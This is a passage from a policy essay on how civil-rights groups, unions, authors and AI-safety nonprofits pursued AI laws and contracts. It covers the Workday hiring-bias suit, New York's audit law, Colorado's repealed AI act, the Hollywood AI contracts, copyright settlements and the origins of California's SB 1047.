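The Algorithmic Justice League supplied evidence of bias. In a 2018 study, its founder, the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini, and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial systems that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The worst system misclassified 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women, while none misclassified more than 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men.

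Disability groups had a harder problem, because disabilities differ so much that a single selection rate can't capture them. In 2025 the ACLU filed a complaint for a Deaf Indigenous woman who had sought a promotion at the software company Intuit. She said Intuit refused to provide human captioning for an automated video interview made by HireVue, then rejected her and advised her to practise "active listening". Both companies denied wrongdoing.

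Tenants organised building by building, and in 2019 residents of Atlantic Plaza Towers in Brooklyn made their landlord drop a plan for face-recognition locks. In Massachusetts, renters with housing vouchers sued the screening company SafeRent over its scores and won a settlement of about $2.3 million in 2024.

Most of these groups wanted fairly similar things from legislators. In 2020 the Leadership Conference and its allies published principles saying that hiring software should not discriminate and should measure only what matters for the job. The principles also called for employers to explain the software to applicants, independent auditors to test it, and regulators to check it. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a federal bill first introduced in 2019, would have required companies to assess the effects of such systems, but it never passed.

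### Robert Williams and the Detroit police

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on his front lawn, while his wife and two young daughters watched, and held him for about 30 hours. Face-recognition software had matched his old driving-licence photograph to a blurry frame of security video from a shop where someone had stolen watches in 2018. A security contractor who had not seen the theft then picked him out of a photo line-up.

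Williams learned about the software because detectives showed him the picture, which plainly wasn't him. Unlike almost all victims of hiring software, he knew what had happened, could prove it, and had a story that anyone could follow. The ACLU sued on his behalf in 2021.

In the settlement of June 2024, Detroit paid $300,000 and agreed that its police would not arrest someone on a face match alone, or put a matched person in a photo line-up without other evidence. The city also agreed to review cases back to 2017, and a federal court can enforce the terms for four years. Detroit police had wrongly arrested at least two other people after false matches, both of them Black, like Williams. One of them, Porcha Woodruff, was eight months pregnant.

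But the settlement binds only one police department, and the court's supervision ends in 2028. Williams testified to Congress in 2021, and Congress has passed no law on the subject. Some states, including Maine and Maryland, have limited police use of face recognition. But California let a three-year ban on face recognition in police body cameras lapse at the start of 2023, and Virginia loosened a near-ban in 2022.

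Schneider and Ingram's theory predicted that people whom police wrongly suspect would get less legal protection than children, even if they were well known. The record fits that prediction, but it could also be that laws restricting police are harder to pass because police are more popular than chatbot companies.

### Derek Mobley against Workday

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 with a disability. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's hiring software and was rejected every time. Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* that some rejections allegedly came within hours, which made him suspect that no person had read his applications. He sued Workday in February 2023.

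The plaintiffs, citing a Workday witness, count more than 356 million applications through the company's recruiting software in 2024 and more than 27 million job offers. That is about 13 applications per offer, so someone rejected a hundred times did much worse than the average of seven or eight offers per hundred applications. But some people get several offers and others apply for jobs they have little chance of getting, so the figures justify only looking at the software's records.

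Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim that Workday meant to discriminate. She let Mobley continue with a claim of "disparate impact", the legal theory that a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group more than others without a good enough reason. In 2024 she accepted that a software vendor might be liable as the agent of the employers it serves. That ruling matters well beyond this case because most employers rent their software.

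In May 2025 Lin allowed Mobley to notify other applicants over 40 and invite them to join. Workday had objected that the group could include hundreds of millions of people. Lin answered that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice", according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). More than 15,000 people joined. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reported that in June 2026 she mostly refused to dismiss new claims, including one that the software penalises signs of disability such as gaps in a work history.

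Workday denies all of it and says its tools look only at qualifications. On 10 November 2026 it asked Lin to break up the age group and to refuse a wider class action on race, sex, age and disability. Its arguments, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises, come close to a list of everything that makes this harm hard to see:

- For most of the 15,000, Workday says, there is no evidence that its AI scored them at all.
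- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data that Workday handed over does not include it.
- Applicants report the same silence or rejection from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that hadn't.

These are one side's claims, and Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she agrees with Workday, the age claims will become individual suits (Mills 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). Few people would sue alone over a job they might not have gotten anyway.

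Private firms represent Mobley, so his suit is not a civil-rights organisation's test case. The EEOC at first backed him against Workday's attempt to have the suit dismissed, but it later deleted its guidance on AI and disparate impact. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate-impact theory. An order can't repeal a statute, so Mobley could continue without federal support.

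### New York City's bias audits

A New York City council member proposed a law on hiring software in early 2020, and the council enacted it as Local Law 144 in late 2021. It bars employers from using certain automated tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for racial and sex disparities within the past year. Employers must post a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool. After two delays, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

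The law sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.4 has complied, but anyone who sues it under another law could use that ratio as evidence. Employers with bad results therefore have a good reason to keep them private.

Under the city's rules, a tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human. An employer can therefore avoid an audit by saying it relies on the tool less, even if another company using the same software needs one. Industry lobbying helped shape this definition and helped keep age and disability out of the audits, according to earlier research described in *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025).

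For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers as if they were applying for jobs, five months after enforcement began. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. An employer without an audit may not be breaking the law. It might use no such tool, or might have decided that its tool falls outside the rules, and nobody outside the company can check. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". It is a worse problem than a low compliance rate because researchers can't tell whether the law has reduced discrimination or increased it.

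The published audits are not much help. Of the impact ratios the students found, 96 per cent exceeded 0.8, roughly what one would expect if employers with worse ratios did not publish them. Gerchick and colleagues, from the ACLU and several universities, later collected 116 audits and found that missing data could often hide a violation. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women advance, giving a ratio of 0.84, above the 0.8 mark. If the tool also rejected 40 women who did not state their sex, the true rate for women is 42 in 140, and the ratio falls to 0.60.

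Auditors can also hide bias by combining results from different jobs. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women for engineering posts, and the reverse for nursing posts. Each job has a ratio of 0.6 and fails the four-fifths test. When the jobs are combined, 80 of 200 men and 80 of 200 women advance, which gives a ratio of 1. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) points out that the city, in its worked example, seems to tell auditors to merge data this way, even across employers.

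The department waits for complaints before enforcing the law, and applicants can't sue under it. The state comptroller audited the department's work up to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that when the comptroller's staff called the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75 per cent of the calls were misrouted. It also reports that the department found one problem in 32 companies' posted audits, where the comptroller's staff found at least 17. The department has agreed to most of the recommended changes, but the definition will still rely on what employers say about themselves unless the department changes its rules.

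### Illinois amends an old law

Illinois passed a much simpler law, House Bill 3773, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in August 2024. It amends the state's Human Rights Act to bar employers from using AI in hiring, promotion or dismissal if the effect is to discriminate against a protected group, and from using postcodes as a stand-in for race. Employers must also tell workers and applicants when they use AI for such decisions. AI Law Tracker lists the law as in effect since 1 January 2026.

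It doesn't require audits, impact assessments or published ratios. But it benefits from being part of the Human Rights Act, under which an agency already takes complaints and people can go to court afterwards. Similarly, since 1 October 2026, employers in Connecticut have been unable to use AI as a defence against a discrimination claim, Mills reports.

A notice that AI was involved gives the woman in the first example a reason to ask whether she was one of the 45, but she won't learn the answer from the notice itself. If she finds a lawyer, the lawyer can use a familiar statute. How often that will happen is still unknown.

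### Colorado: two years of retreat

Colorado's 2024 Senate Bill 24-205 came closest to what the civil-rights groups had asked for. It covered decisions about jobs, housing, loans, insurance, schooling, health care and public services. AI developers and the businesses using their systems would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", and most of those businesses would also have had to assess the systems every year.

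Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed the bill in May 2024 but said he had misgivings. Soon afterwards, Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the bill's main sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, published a letter promising to revise it, citing the technology industry's concerns. The Colorado Sun's *Colorado’s fierce two-year fight over AI regulation ends with watered-down law* (2026) reports that businesses and consumer advocates failed to agree in the regular session of 2025 and again in a special session that August. The legislature then postponed the law's start from February to June 2026 so that the two sides could keep talking.

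A working group and a lawsuit broke the deadlock. Polis set up the group, which included technology, business, labour and legal representatives, and it produced a replacement law. In April 2026 xAI sued to block the original law. According to Lowenstein Sandler, Weiser said he would not enforce that law while the legislature worked on the new one. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court order blocked enforcement on 27 April. The replacement, SB 26-189, passed the legislature in under two weeks, by 57 votes to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate, and Polis signed it on 14 May.

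| | 2024 law | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| **Preventing discrimination** | Duty of reasonable care | No such duty |
| **Paperwork** | Risk programme and yearly impact assessments | Technical documentation from developers; records for three years |
| **After a refusal** | Reasons, correction of data, human review where feasible | Plain account of the AI's role within 30 days, correction of data, human review on request |
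| **Enforcement** | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, with 60 days to fix most violations until 2030 |
| **Who is at fault** | Left to other laws | Rules for dividing fault between developer and user in discrimination suits |

The right-hand column follows the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Individual applicants kept most of what the first law had promised them. The new act dropped the part aimed at patterns that no single applicant can see. CFO Dive notes that the act contains no reference to algorithmic discrimination.

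The People's Alliance for Responsible Technology, a coalition of labour and consumer groups, nonetheless called the replacement "a good first step". Its spokesperson, Kjersten Forseth of the state AFL-CIO, a union federation, cited the provision in the last row of the table. Colorado's new act gives courts a way to divide blame for an employer's decision between the employer and its software vendor. Mobley has spent years arguing that a vendor can share that blame. Representative Javier Mabrey, who voted for the bill, said it did "nowhere near enough" and wanted consumers to be able to sue under it.

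In early December 2026, two and a half years after Colorado passed the country's first broad law on AI decisions, nobody there had yet been able to use it. Its replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Weiser must also finish rules on what companies tell people after a refusal, and he scheduled a hearing on them for 26 October (Mills, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, 2026).

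### Europe postpones too

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 goes further than Colorado ever did. It classes AI for hiring, credit, education, policing and some other uses as "high-risk". Developers of these systems must manage risks, check training data for bias, keep records and design for human oversight, and regulators can fine those that don't.

From 2021, more than 100 civil-society organisations, with European Digital Rights and Access Now prominent among them, had campaigned for stronger protection. They asked that anyone using a high-risk system first assess its effect on fundamental rights, and that people be able to complain. They won both in reduced form. The assessment applies to public bodies and to some private uses, such as credit scoring, but not to most private employers. People can complain to a regulator and demand an explanation of some decisions.

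These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In mid-2025 a group of large European companies asked for a two-year pause, and the European Commission proposed a delay that November, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were late. Civil-society groups objected. Negotiators agreed in May 2026 to move the date for hiring, credit and similar systems to December 2027. Most of the text remains, unlike in Colorado, but European job applicants are also still waiting for its protections.

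### What business says, and the reply

Critics of these laws make a serious argument that, because discrimination is already illegal, a law on AI discrimination mostly adds paperwork, which a large bank can afford but a start-up may not. Vendors also say they don't make the decisions. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge".

xAI attacked Colorado's original duty as unconstitutionally vague, since a company can't easily know what "reasonable" steps against algorithmic discrimination are. Polis had a related complaint when he signed the law. He thought discrimination laws usually aim at intentional conduct, while this one regulated results.

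No law makes employers publish impact ratios for their human recruiters, who may be more biased than the software that replaces them. If only software needs an audit, a cautious company might go back to relying on managers' hunches, which leave no records.

The groups reply that federal law has covered unintended discrimination in employment since a Supreme Court decision of 1971, so Colorado did not invent liability for discriminatory results. The older statutes also depend on victims recognising that they have been harmed, and audits and notices are meant to give them the information they need to do so. One prejudiced manager can harm the applicants to one company, but more than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software, and a fault in a widely used tool could harm the same person's applications to many employers.

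The critics were largely right about paperwork in New York, where the audits cost money and give applicants almost no information. But this was because employers could choose whether to be covered, and auditors could merge the data until a disparity disappeared. Those flaws are a reason to improve measurement rather than rely on complaints alone, since the people with the strongest grounds for complaint don't know they have them.

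### Why so little lasted

The lack of visible victims explains much of this record. At the time of the students' study, Wright and colleagues knew of no complaint to New York's enforcement agency. Reuters, in a report carried by Claims Journal, attributes the scarcity of lawsuits partly to applicants not knowing about the software. When industry in Colorado asked for changes to the state's law, no local family like the Raines stood beside the governor. Colorado had still passed a strong law without such a family, so visible victims seem to matter more for defending a law than for enacting one.

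Breadth was probably the larger problem for Colorado's SB 24-205, which burdened employers, banks, landlords, insurers, hospitals and schools, nearly all of which already had lobbyists. Adam's Law, by contrast, burdens chatbot companies. The Illinois law, which survived, covers even the smallest employers but requires little of them that the Human Rights Act did not already require.

Partisan conflict is only a partial explanation. Trump's hostility to diversity policies accounts for the EEOC's retreat, and his administration has also attacked state AI laws. But Colorado's Democratic leaders promised to soften their law while Joe Biden was still president, and members of both parties voted for the replacement. A bill much like Colorado's stalled in Connecticut in 2024 when Governor Ned Lamont, also a Democrat, threatened a veto. Virginia's Republican governor, Glenn Youngkin, vetoed a similar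 bill in March 2025, but he mainly cited the burden on business.

The older civil-rights statutes gave critics their best argument against new laws, just as the wire-fraud statute made a law on cloned voices look less urgent. But they also support most of what civil-rights advocates can still use, including the Illinois amendment and Mobley's suit, which rest on them directly. Those protections came with agencies, courts and decades of precedent. To remove them, a legislature would have to vote openly to weaken a civil-rights act, whereas Colorado only had to repeal a law that no one had ever relied on.

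## What did performers, writers and unions win, by contract and by law?

In May 2023 more than 11,000 American film and television writers went on strike, partly over AI, though few had yet lost work to it. Actors followed in July. Both groups won contracts that restrict how studios use AI, and performers later won state laws against copying their voices and faces without consent. Unions in other industries got less from legislatures. Authors and illustrators, most of whom can't strike, mainly went to court.

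### Members, dues and strikes

Unlike the job applicants whom screening software rejects, actors and writers belonged to unions before generative AI arrived. SAG-AFTRA has about 160,000 members, whose dues pay for negotiators, lawyers and full-time lobbyists, so it could respond to AI without first finding supporters or a donor. Olson described this as by-product lobbying. The union's members can also strike, and a studio can't film for long without actors.

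SAG-AFTRA uses legislation to supplement its bargaining, and it also backed SB 1047, the 2024 bill on catastrophic risk. The California Federation of Labor Unions, the state's main alliance of unions, lobbies for about 2.3 million workers in industries from trucking to nursing.

### The strikes of 2023

The writers demanded that only people write "literary material", the contract's term for scripts and outlines, and that studios stop using AI output as "source material" for a writer to adapt. The Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which bargains for the studios, rejected both demands and offered annual meetings about AI, according to National Law Review's *Automating Entertainment* (2023).

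After a 148-day strike, the writers got most of what they had asked for. WGA's *Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for Writers Guild members, sets out the terms. Nothing that AI writes counts as literary material, a definition that determines pay and credit. Without it, a studio could generate a rough screenplay, hire a writer to fix it and pay her only for a rewrite. Under the agreement, she counts as the screenplay's first writer, so studios can still generate scripts but save much less by doing so. A company also can't require her to use AI, and must tell her if it gives her AI-generated material.

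The actors struck for 118 days. Their union said studios wanted to scan background actors once and reuse the scans for any purpose, in return for half a day's pay, according to the Authors Guild's *SAG-AFTRA Agreement Establishes Important AI Safeguards*. The AMPTP disputed the union's account.

Under the 2023 contract, a producer must normally give a principal actor 48 hours' notice before a scan. The actor has to sign or initial a separate consent that includes a "reasonably specific description" of how the producer will use the digital replica. A different use needs new consent. Producers also can't use replicas of background actors to hire fewer people than they would otherwise need.

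A producer can still refuse to hire an actor who won't agree to a scan, according to SAG-AFTRA's *FAQs on AI*. The right to refuse a scan therefore protects a star more than an actor auditioning for a two-line part.

The contract also allowed "synthetic performers", AI-generated characters that are not copies of any particular actor, as long as the producer notified the union and bargained over them. Axios' *Actors get AI compensation in historic contract* (2023) reported that Justine Bateman, a film-maker who had advised the union on AI, attacked this concession. Los Angeles Times' *SAG-AFTRA leaders defend AI protections* (2023) reported the union leaders' reply that they needed some language in the contract before they could improve it. In December, 78 per cent of voting members approved the deal.

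### What a contract can reach

Both agreements rest on federal labour law, which requires an employer to bargain with its workers' chosen union over wages, hours and working conditions. Once the two sides sign, the terms protect every worker the contract covers, including those who voted against it. If a producer ignores an arbitrator's award, the union can ask a federal court to enforce it.

The same law limits what a union can insist on. SAG-AFTRA told members that employers had to discuss some uses of AI but not others, and that nobody was sure where the line was. It gave this as one reason for not seeking a ban.

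The contract also cannot bind outsiders, such as an app developer who clones an actor's voice or a stranger who puts her face in an advertisement. It does not protect novelists, illustrators or performers on non-union productions.

### From the video-game strike to the 2026 contracts

SAG-AFTRA went on strike against the major video-game companies in July 2024. AI was the main obstacle to a deal, according to PC Gamer's *The videogame voice actors' strike officially ends as performers ratify agreement*. The union let other producers keep working if they accepted its terms. When 80 games had signed up, SAG-AFTRA's *80 video games agree to union’s A.I. terms* argued that this proved the terms were achievable. But some of those games were covered by agreements designed for smaller budgets, so they were weak evidence of what the largest publishers would accept.

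The video game strike ended with a contract that 95 per cent of voters approved in July 2025. It requires consent and disclosure for digital replicas and lets performers suspend their consent to new AI material during a strike, as Graphic Policy's *SAG-AFTRA Members Approve the 2025 Video Game Agreement* (2025) reported. Under the 2023 film contract, a producer could still use an actor's digital replica during a strike if the actor had agreed to that use beforehand.

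Film and television actors closed that gap in 2026 without striking. Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) lists the changes, which build on the 2023 language much as the union's leaders had said they would:

| | 2023 contract | 2026 contract |
|---|---|---|
| **Replica made from ordinary footage, without a scan** | Not explicitly covered | Same protections as a scanned replica |
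| **Replica the producer did not create** | Consent required, pay negotiable | At least a day performer's rate, plus payments for reuse where a human performance would earn them |
| **Dubbing into another language** | No consent required | Consent required for productions that start filming from July 2027 |
| **Strikes** | Earlier consent remains valid | No use that needs consent if the actor could refuse to work |
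| **Synthetic performers** | Notice and bargaining | Must also bring "significant additional value" |
| **Licensing performances to train AI** | No provision | Notice to the union and a meeting on request |

The union had also considered what Hollywood called the "Tilly Tax", after Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated actress. Under it, a producer who used a synthetic performer would have paid the union what a human would have earned in the role. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* reports that studio sources called this a non-starter because synthetic performers were still hypothetical for them.

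Under the compromise, a producer must show that a synthetic performer adds significant value compared with both a human actor and a digital replica of one. The contract doesn't define "significant additional value". If the two sides can't agree, an arbitrator can award more than a human would have earned. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, thinks a month of bargaining and the risk of losing will deter producers. That seems plausible while the rule is new, but one early ruling in a producer's favour could remove much of the deterrent.

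The writers' 2026 negotiations concentrated on their health fund. The guild kept all of the 2023 AI protections. According to its summary of the contract, a new term also requires studios to tell the guild when they license scripts to train a commercial AI system. The guild can ask to discuss payment but has no right to be paid or to refuse the licence. Screen Daily reported that 4,738 members voted on the deal, compared with about 9,000 after the 2023 strike.

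### Studios and record labels as allies

In April 2023 an anonymous musician released "Heart on My Sleeve", a song with AI imitations of Drake and The Weeknd, who both recorded for labels owned by Universal Music. Copyright in a recording doesn't stop someone from making a new one in a similar voice, so record labels had their own reasons to want a law on likeness.

Tennessee, home to much of the country-music business, unanimously passed the ELVIS Act in March 2024. The act added voices to the state's existing protection for names and likenesses, and it covers companies that supply tools whose primary purpose is to make unauthorised copies. A label with an exclusive contract can sue on an artist's behalf, so the law also protects the label's investment.

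California passed two laws that September. AB 2602 deals with broad permissions that companies put in the fine print. SAG-AFTRA had found contracts that gave producers the right to an actor's "simulated likeness and voice", and argued that such clauses were void, but no arbitrator had ruled on them. AB 2602 makes a clause unenforceable if all of the following are true:

- it allows a digital replica to do work that the person would otherwise have done in person;
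- it does not include a reasonably specific description of the intended uses;
- neither a lawyer nor a union represented the person in the way the law requires.

The actors' 2023 contract already included the test of a reasonably specific description. AB 2602 extended that test to people without a union.

AB 1836 lets a dead performer's heirs claim at least $10,000 from anyone who puts a digital replica of the performer in a film or recording without permission, with exceptions for uses such as news and satire.

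New York adopted a rule much like AB 2602 in 2024 and passed two more laws in December 2025. One requires the consent of heirs for some commercial uses of a dead performer's replica. The other requires advertisers to disclose synthetic performers, with penalties of $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones, which are small sums for a large advertiser.

The NO FAKES Act would create a federal right to control one's voice and likeness (McDermott, 2026, *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*). Platforms would have to remove unlicensed AI copies (Roll Call, 2026, *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*). SAG-AFTRA, the three major record companies and the Motion Picture Association, which represents the studios, supported earlier versions of the bill.

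The studios' position is consistent with their interests. They want to use replicas themselves, so every consent rule in a contract costs them money or causes delays. A stranger's replica of an actor, however, may compete with a studio's own films. One national rule could also be easier for studios to follow than a different one in each state, especially if it has exceptions for satire and films about real people.

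The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the NO FAKES Act on 18 June 2026. A few senators raised free-speech concerns but thought they could resolve them before a full vote, according to Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel*. The bill was still awaiting that vote in mid-July, almost three years after senators released the first draft (Siler, 2026, *Senate Judiciary Committee Unanimously Advances NO FAKES Act*). It had the support of an organised profession and most of its employers, yet the TAKE IT DOWN Act took only 11 months from introduction to signature. A new property right in every American's voice is harder to draft than a ban on fake nudes, which may partly explain why the NO FAKES Act has taken longer.

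### Why authors went to court

AI companies train their models on huge collections of text and images, much of it under copyright. Authors and artists asked for legislation, and the Writers Guild backed a 2024 bill in Congress that would have made companies disclose the copyrighted works they used. The bill expired without becoming law.

Copyright owners already had a right to sue. If they registered a work in time, they could claim between $750 and $150,000 for it without proving how much they had lost. Authors and illustrators could rarely strike, because most are self-employed and would risk breaking antitrust law by agreeing on prices.

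Screenwriters were in a different position. Studios usually own the scripts they commission, so the writers again needed help from companies they had recently struck against. In December 2024 the Writers Guild wrote to the heads of seven companies, asking them to act against AI developers. Written By's *Guild Stays on Top of AI Developments* describes the letter as urging studios to "come off the sidelines". Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney in June 2025.

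The main legal question is whether training AI on copyrighted work is "fair use", an exception that allows some copying without permission. University of Utah law professor Contreras (2026) lists three decisions, including one in which a Delaware judge ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had used Thomson Reuters's material to build a competing legal-research service. Ross's appeal was still undecided in late July 2026.

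The other two decisions came from California in June 2025. Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic could train its models on books it had acquired legally, but that downloading pirated copies was not fair use. Judge Vince Chhabria thought that training without permission would usually be unlawful, but he ruled for Meta because the authors suing the company had not produced enough evidence.

Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion. A judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026, and several people appealed, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* lists a first payment of $2,203.56 per book, about 70 per cent of the full amount for each book, due in the week of 23 November. The full amount would be about $3,150 per book, or about $1,575 for an author who splits it equally with a publisher, the default for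 most books.

The settlement penalized Anthropic for how it obtained the books. Anthropic said none of its commercially released models were trained on the pirated collections, according to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026). Anthropic must destroy the pirated files, but the settlement doesn't stop it from buying books and training on them. Authors can still sue over its future conduct or its models' output.

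A larger test is under way in New York, where authors and newspapers are suing OpenAI and Microsoft. Some plaintiffs rely on a theory of "market dilution", which Chhabria had also favoured. Under this theory, large numbers of AI-written books can reduce demand for books written by people, even if no AI book copies an existing one. SAG-AFTRA, the Writers Guild and other entertainment unions filed a brief for the plaintiffs in October 2026.

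Authors disagree about such a rule. The Authors Alliance, which supports wider use of copyrighted work, argues that it would extend beyond AI and could also hurt people who build on earlier books (Kang, *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, 2026). The objection is reasonable, since new books compete with old ones all the time. The plaintiffs' best answer is that no human author can produce thousands of competing books in a week. The two sides finished their written arguments in November, but the court had not yet scheduled a hearing, according to the Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026).

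### California's workplace laws

In 2025 the California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored SB 7, which supporters called the No Robo Bosses Act. The bill would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers. It would also have required employers to tell workers in writing about such systems, and allowed disciplined workers to request the data behind the decision.

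The California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups argued that SB 7 would be expensive and would cover ordinary software. Newsom vetoed it that October, objecting to "unfocused notification requirements" that would apply to even the most innocuous tools.

The federation came back with narrower bills. ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reported that Newsom signed four of them on 30 September 2026, his last day to act on bills before leaving office in January. SB 947 keeps SB 7's central rule that an employer can't discipline or dismiss someone based on software alone. The protections the Governor of California listed don't include the broad notices or the right to request data, so these were probably dropped to get his signature.

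The effect of SB 947 now depends largely on what counts as human review. The law will change little if a manager can comply by clicking "approve" on whatever the software recommends. A manager who has to look into the facts might catch a mistake, such as a warehouse system that treats a medical absence as idleness.

SB 951 requires employers to disclose when AI causes a mass layoff, a relocation or the closure of a workplace. California employers already had to announce many such events in advance, so SB 951 mainly adds the requirement to disclose AI as the cause. An employer that doesn't want to blame AI can cite falling sales instead, which will often be hard to disprove.

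AB 1331 and AB 1883 deal with surveillance. As introduced in 2025, AB 1331 would have protected break rooms and cafeterias as well as bathrooms. The only surveillance rule the governor's office listed after the signing was a ban on monitoring tools in workplace bathrooms. California had long prohibited employers from recording audio or video there, so the new ban matters mainly for other kinds of tracking.

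Lorena Gonzalez, the federation's president, said the four laws showed how "we can begin to put guardrails on AI at work", and that unions must keep pushing for more. Unions can try to amend the laws later, much as actors could with their 2023 contract. But the federation got much less for its 2.3 million workers than SAG-AFTRA had won for 160,000.

### Did organisation matter more than victims?

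Most writers and actors who voted to strike feared a loss that had not yet happened to them. Even in 2026, studio sources called synthetic performers hypothetical. Some artists had been harmed, such as the singers whose voices "Heart on My Sleeve" imitated, but the writers walked out over AI without a famous case of it replacing a screenwriter. A group that could stop production evidently did not need identifiable victims.

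Being organised wasn't enough either. The Teamsters, who represent lorry drivers, backed California bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have required a trained person in large driverless lorries. Both bills passed by wide margins, but Newsom vetoed them. These defeats don't refute Olson, because the opponents were well organised too, but they suggest that it also matters who would bear the burden. The actors needed concessions from a few studios that were losing money during the strike, while SB 7 would have affected employers across the economy.

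The authors' settlement fits Olson's argument less well, because the claimants won $1.5 billion without a union or a strike. Copyright law gave each of them a valuable claim, and lawyers were willing to work for a share of the proceeds. Organisation still seems to have helped. The Authors Guild, other writers' groups and more than 170 publishers supplied contact details, and rights-holders filed claims for 91.3 per cent of the eligible books, compared with a typical rate of about 10 per cent in class actions. However, the payment of $3,000 a book also gave them a much stronger incentive to claim than most class actions offer.

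## Who stood behind the laws on catastrophic AI risk?

A handful of nonprofits led the campaign for laws on catastrophic AI risk. They had no members who could strike, and nobody had yet died in the kind of disaster they feared. In 2024 they got a demanding bill, SB 1047, through California's legislature, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. In 2025 he signed a much weaker one, SB 53, and New York then adopted most of its text in the RAISE Act. These laws left out nearly everything the campaigners had wanted on liability, shutdown and outside audits.

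### The organisations

The computer scientist Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety. In 2023 it published a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Several hundred experts signed it, including the heads of major AI companies. The centre later set up a separate lobbying arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, Ball's hostile account of the bill, quotes the fund's policy counsel, Nathan Calvin, explaining that policymakers, including State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco, had been asking for help.

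Encode Justice, now usually called Encode, is the only group in this circle with anything close to a mass membership. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a blog post that draws on anonymous supporters of the bill, describes it as a movement of a thousand young people around the world. SAG-AFTRA, by comparison, has about 160 times as many members.

The Future of Life Institute organised a 2023 open letter asking AI companies to pause training their most powerful models for six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but signing a letter online is a much smaller commitment than paying union dues. The Secure AI Project works on state bills. Americans for Responsible Innovation, led by the former congressman Brad Carson, lobbies mainly in Washington.

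Many people in these organisations come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good. Some effective altruists give priority to AI because extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent all future generations, so they think even a small reduction in its probability is worth a great deal. Their reasoning resembles that in Olson's footnote on utopian movements. Fortune (2024) reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with well-known ties to the movement, funded the Center for AI Safety. The field is small, and people move between its organisations. Calvin, for example, later became Encode's general counsel.

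Employees of the AI companies are the least expected supporters of these laws. In September 2024, at least 113 current and former employees of five companies signed a letter supporting SB 1047, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, an encyclopedia article on the bill. Three of those companies opposed the bill. These employees are hard to dismiss as alarmists because they know the technology first-hand, though many also own shares in the companies they want regulated.

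### SB 1047

Senator Wiener was discussing AI safety by March 2023, according to *Things I learned making the SB 1047 documentary*, a film-maker's notes. He also went to "AI salons" in San Francisco, where researchers and entrepreneurs debated the technology's future. He published an outline that September to attract sponsors and introduced the bill in February 2024. Its sponsors were the Action Fund, Encode and Economic Security California Action. Ball writes that the Center for AI Safety drafted the bill "in all but name". Ball opposed the bill, but the supporters' account in Astral Codex Ten also credits the three sponsors with many of its specifics.

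The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. In the form that legislators passed, it would have required a developer to:

- write a safety plan before training and be able to shut the model down completely;
- test before release whether the model could cause or enable a disaster;
- hold the model back if the risk was unreasonable;
- hire an independent auditor to check its compliance.

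This was already a reduced version of the bill. Early drafts let the attorney general sue a developer for negligent safety practices before any harm had occurred. Anthropic asked legislators to remove that power, and in August 2024 they did, so that the state could sue only once harm had happened or was imminent. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* calls this the most significant amendment. The change matters more for catastrophes than for ordinary accidents, because the threat of a later lawsuit may not deter a company that expects a disaster to bankrupt it anyway, and damages would do little for the people killed.

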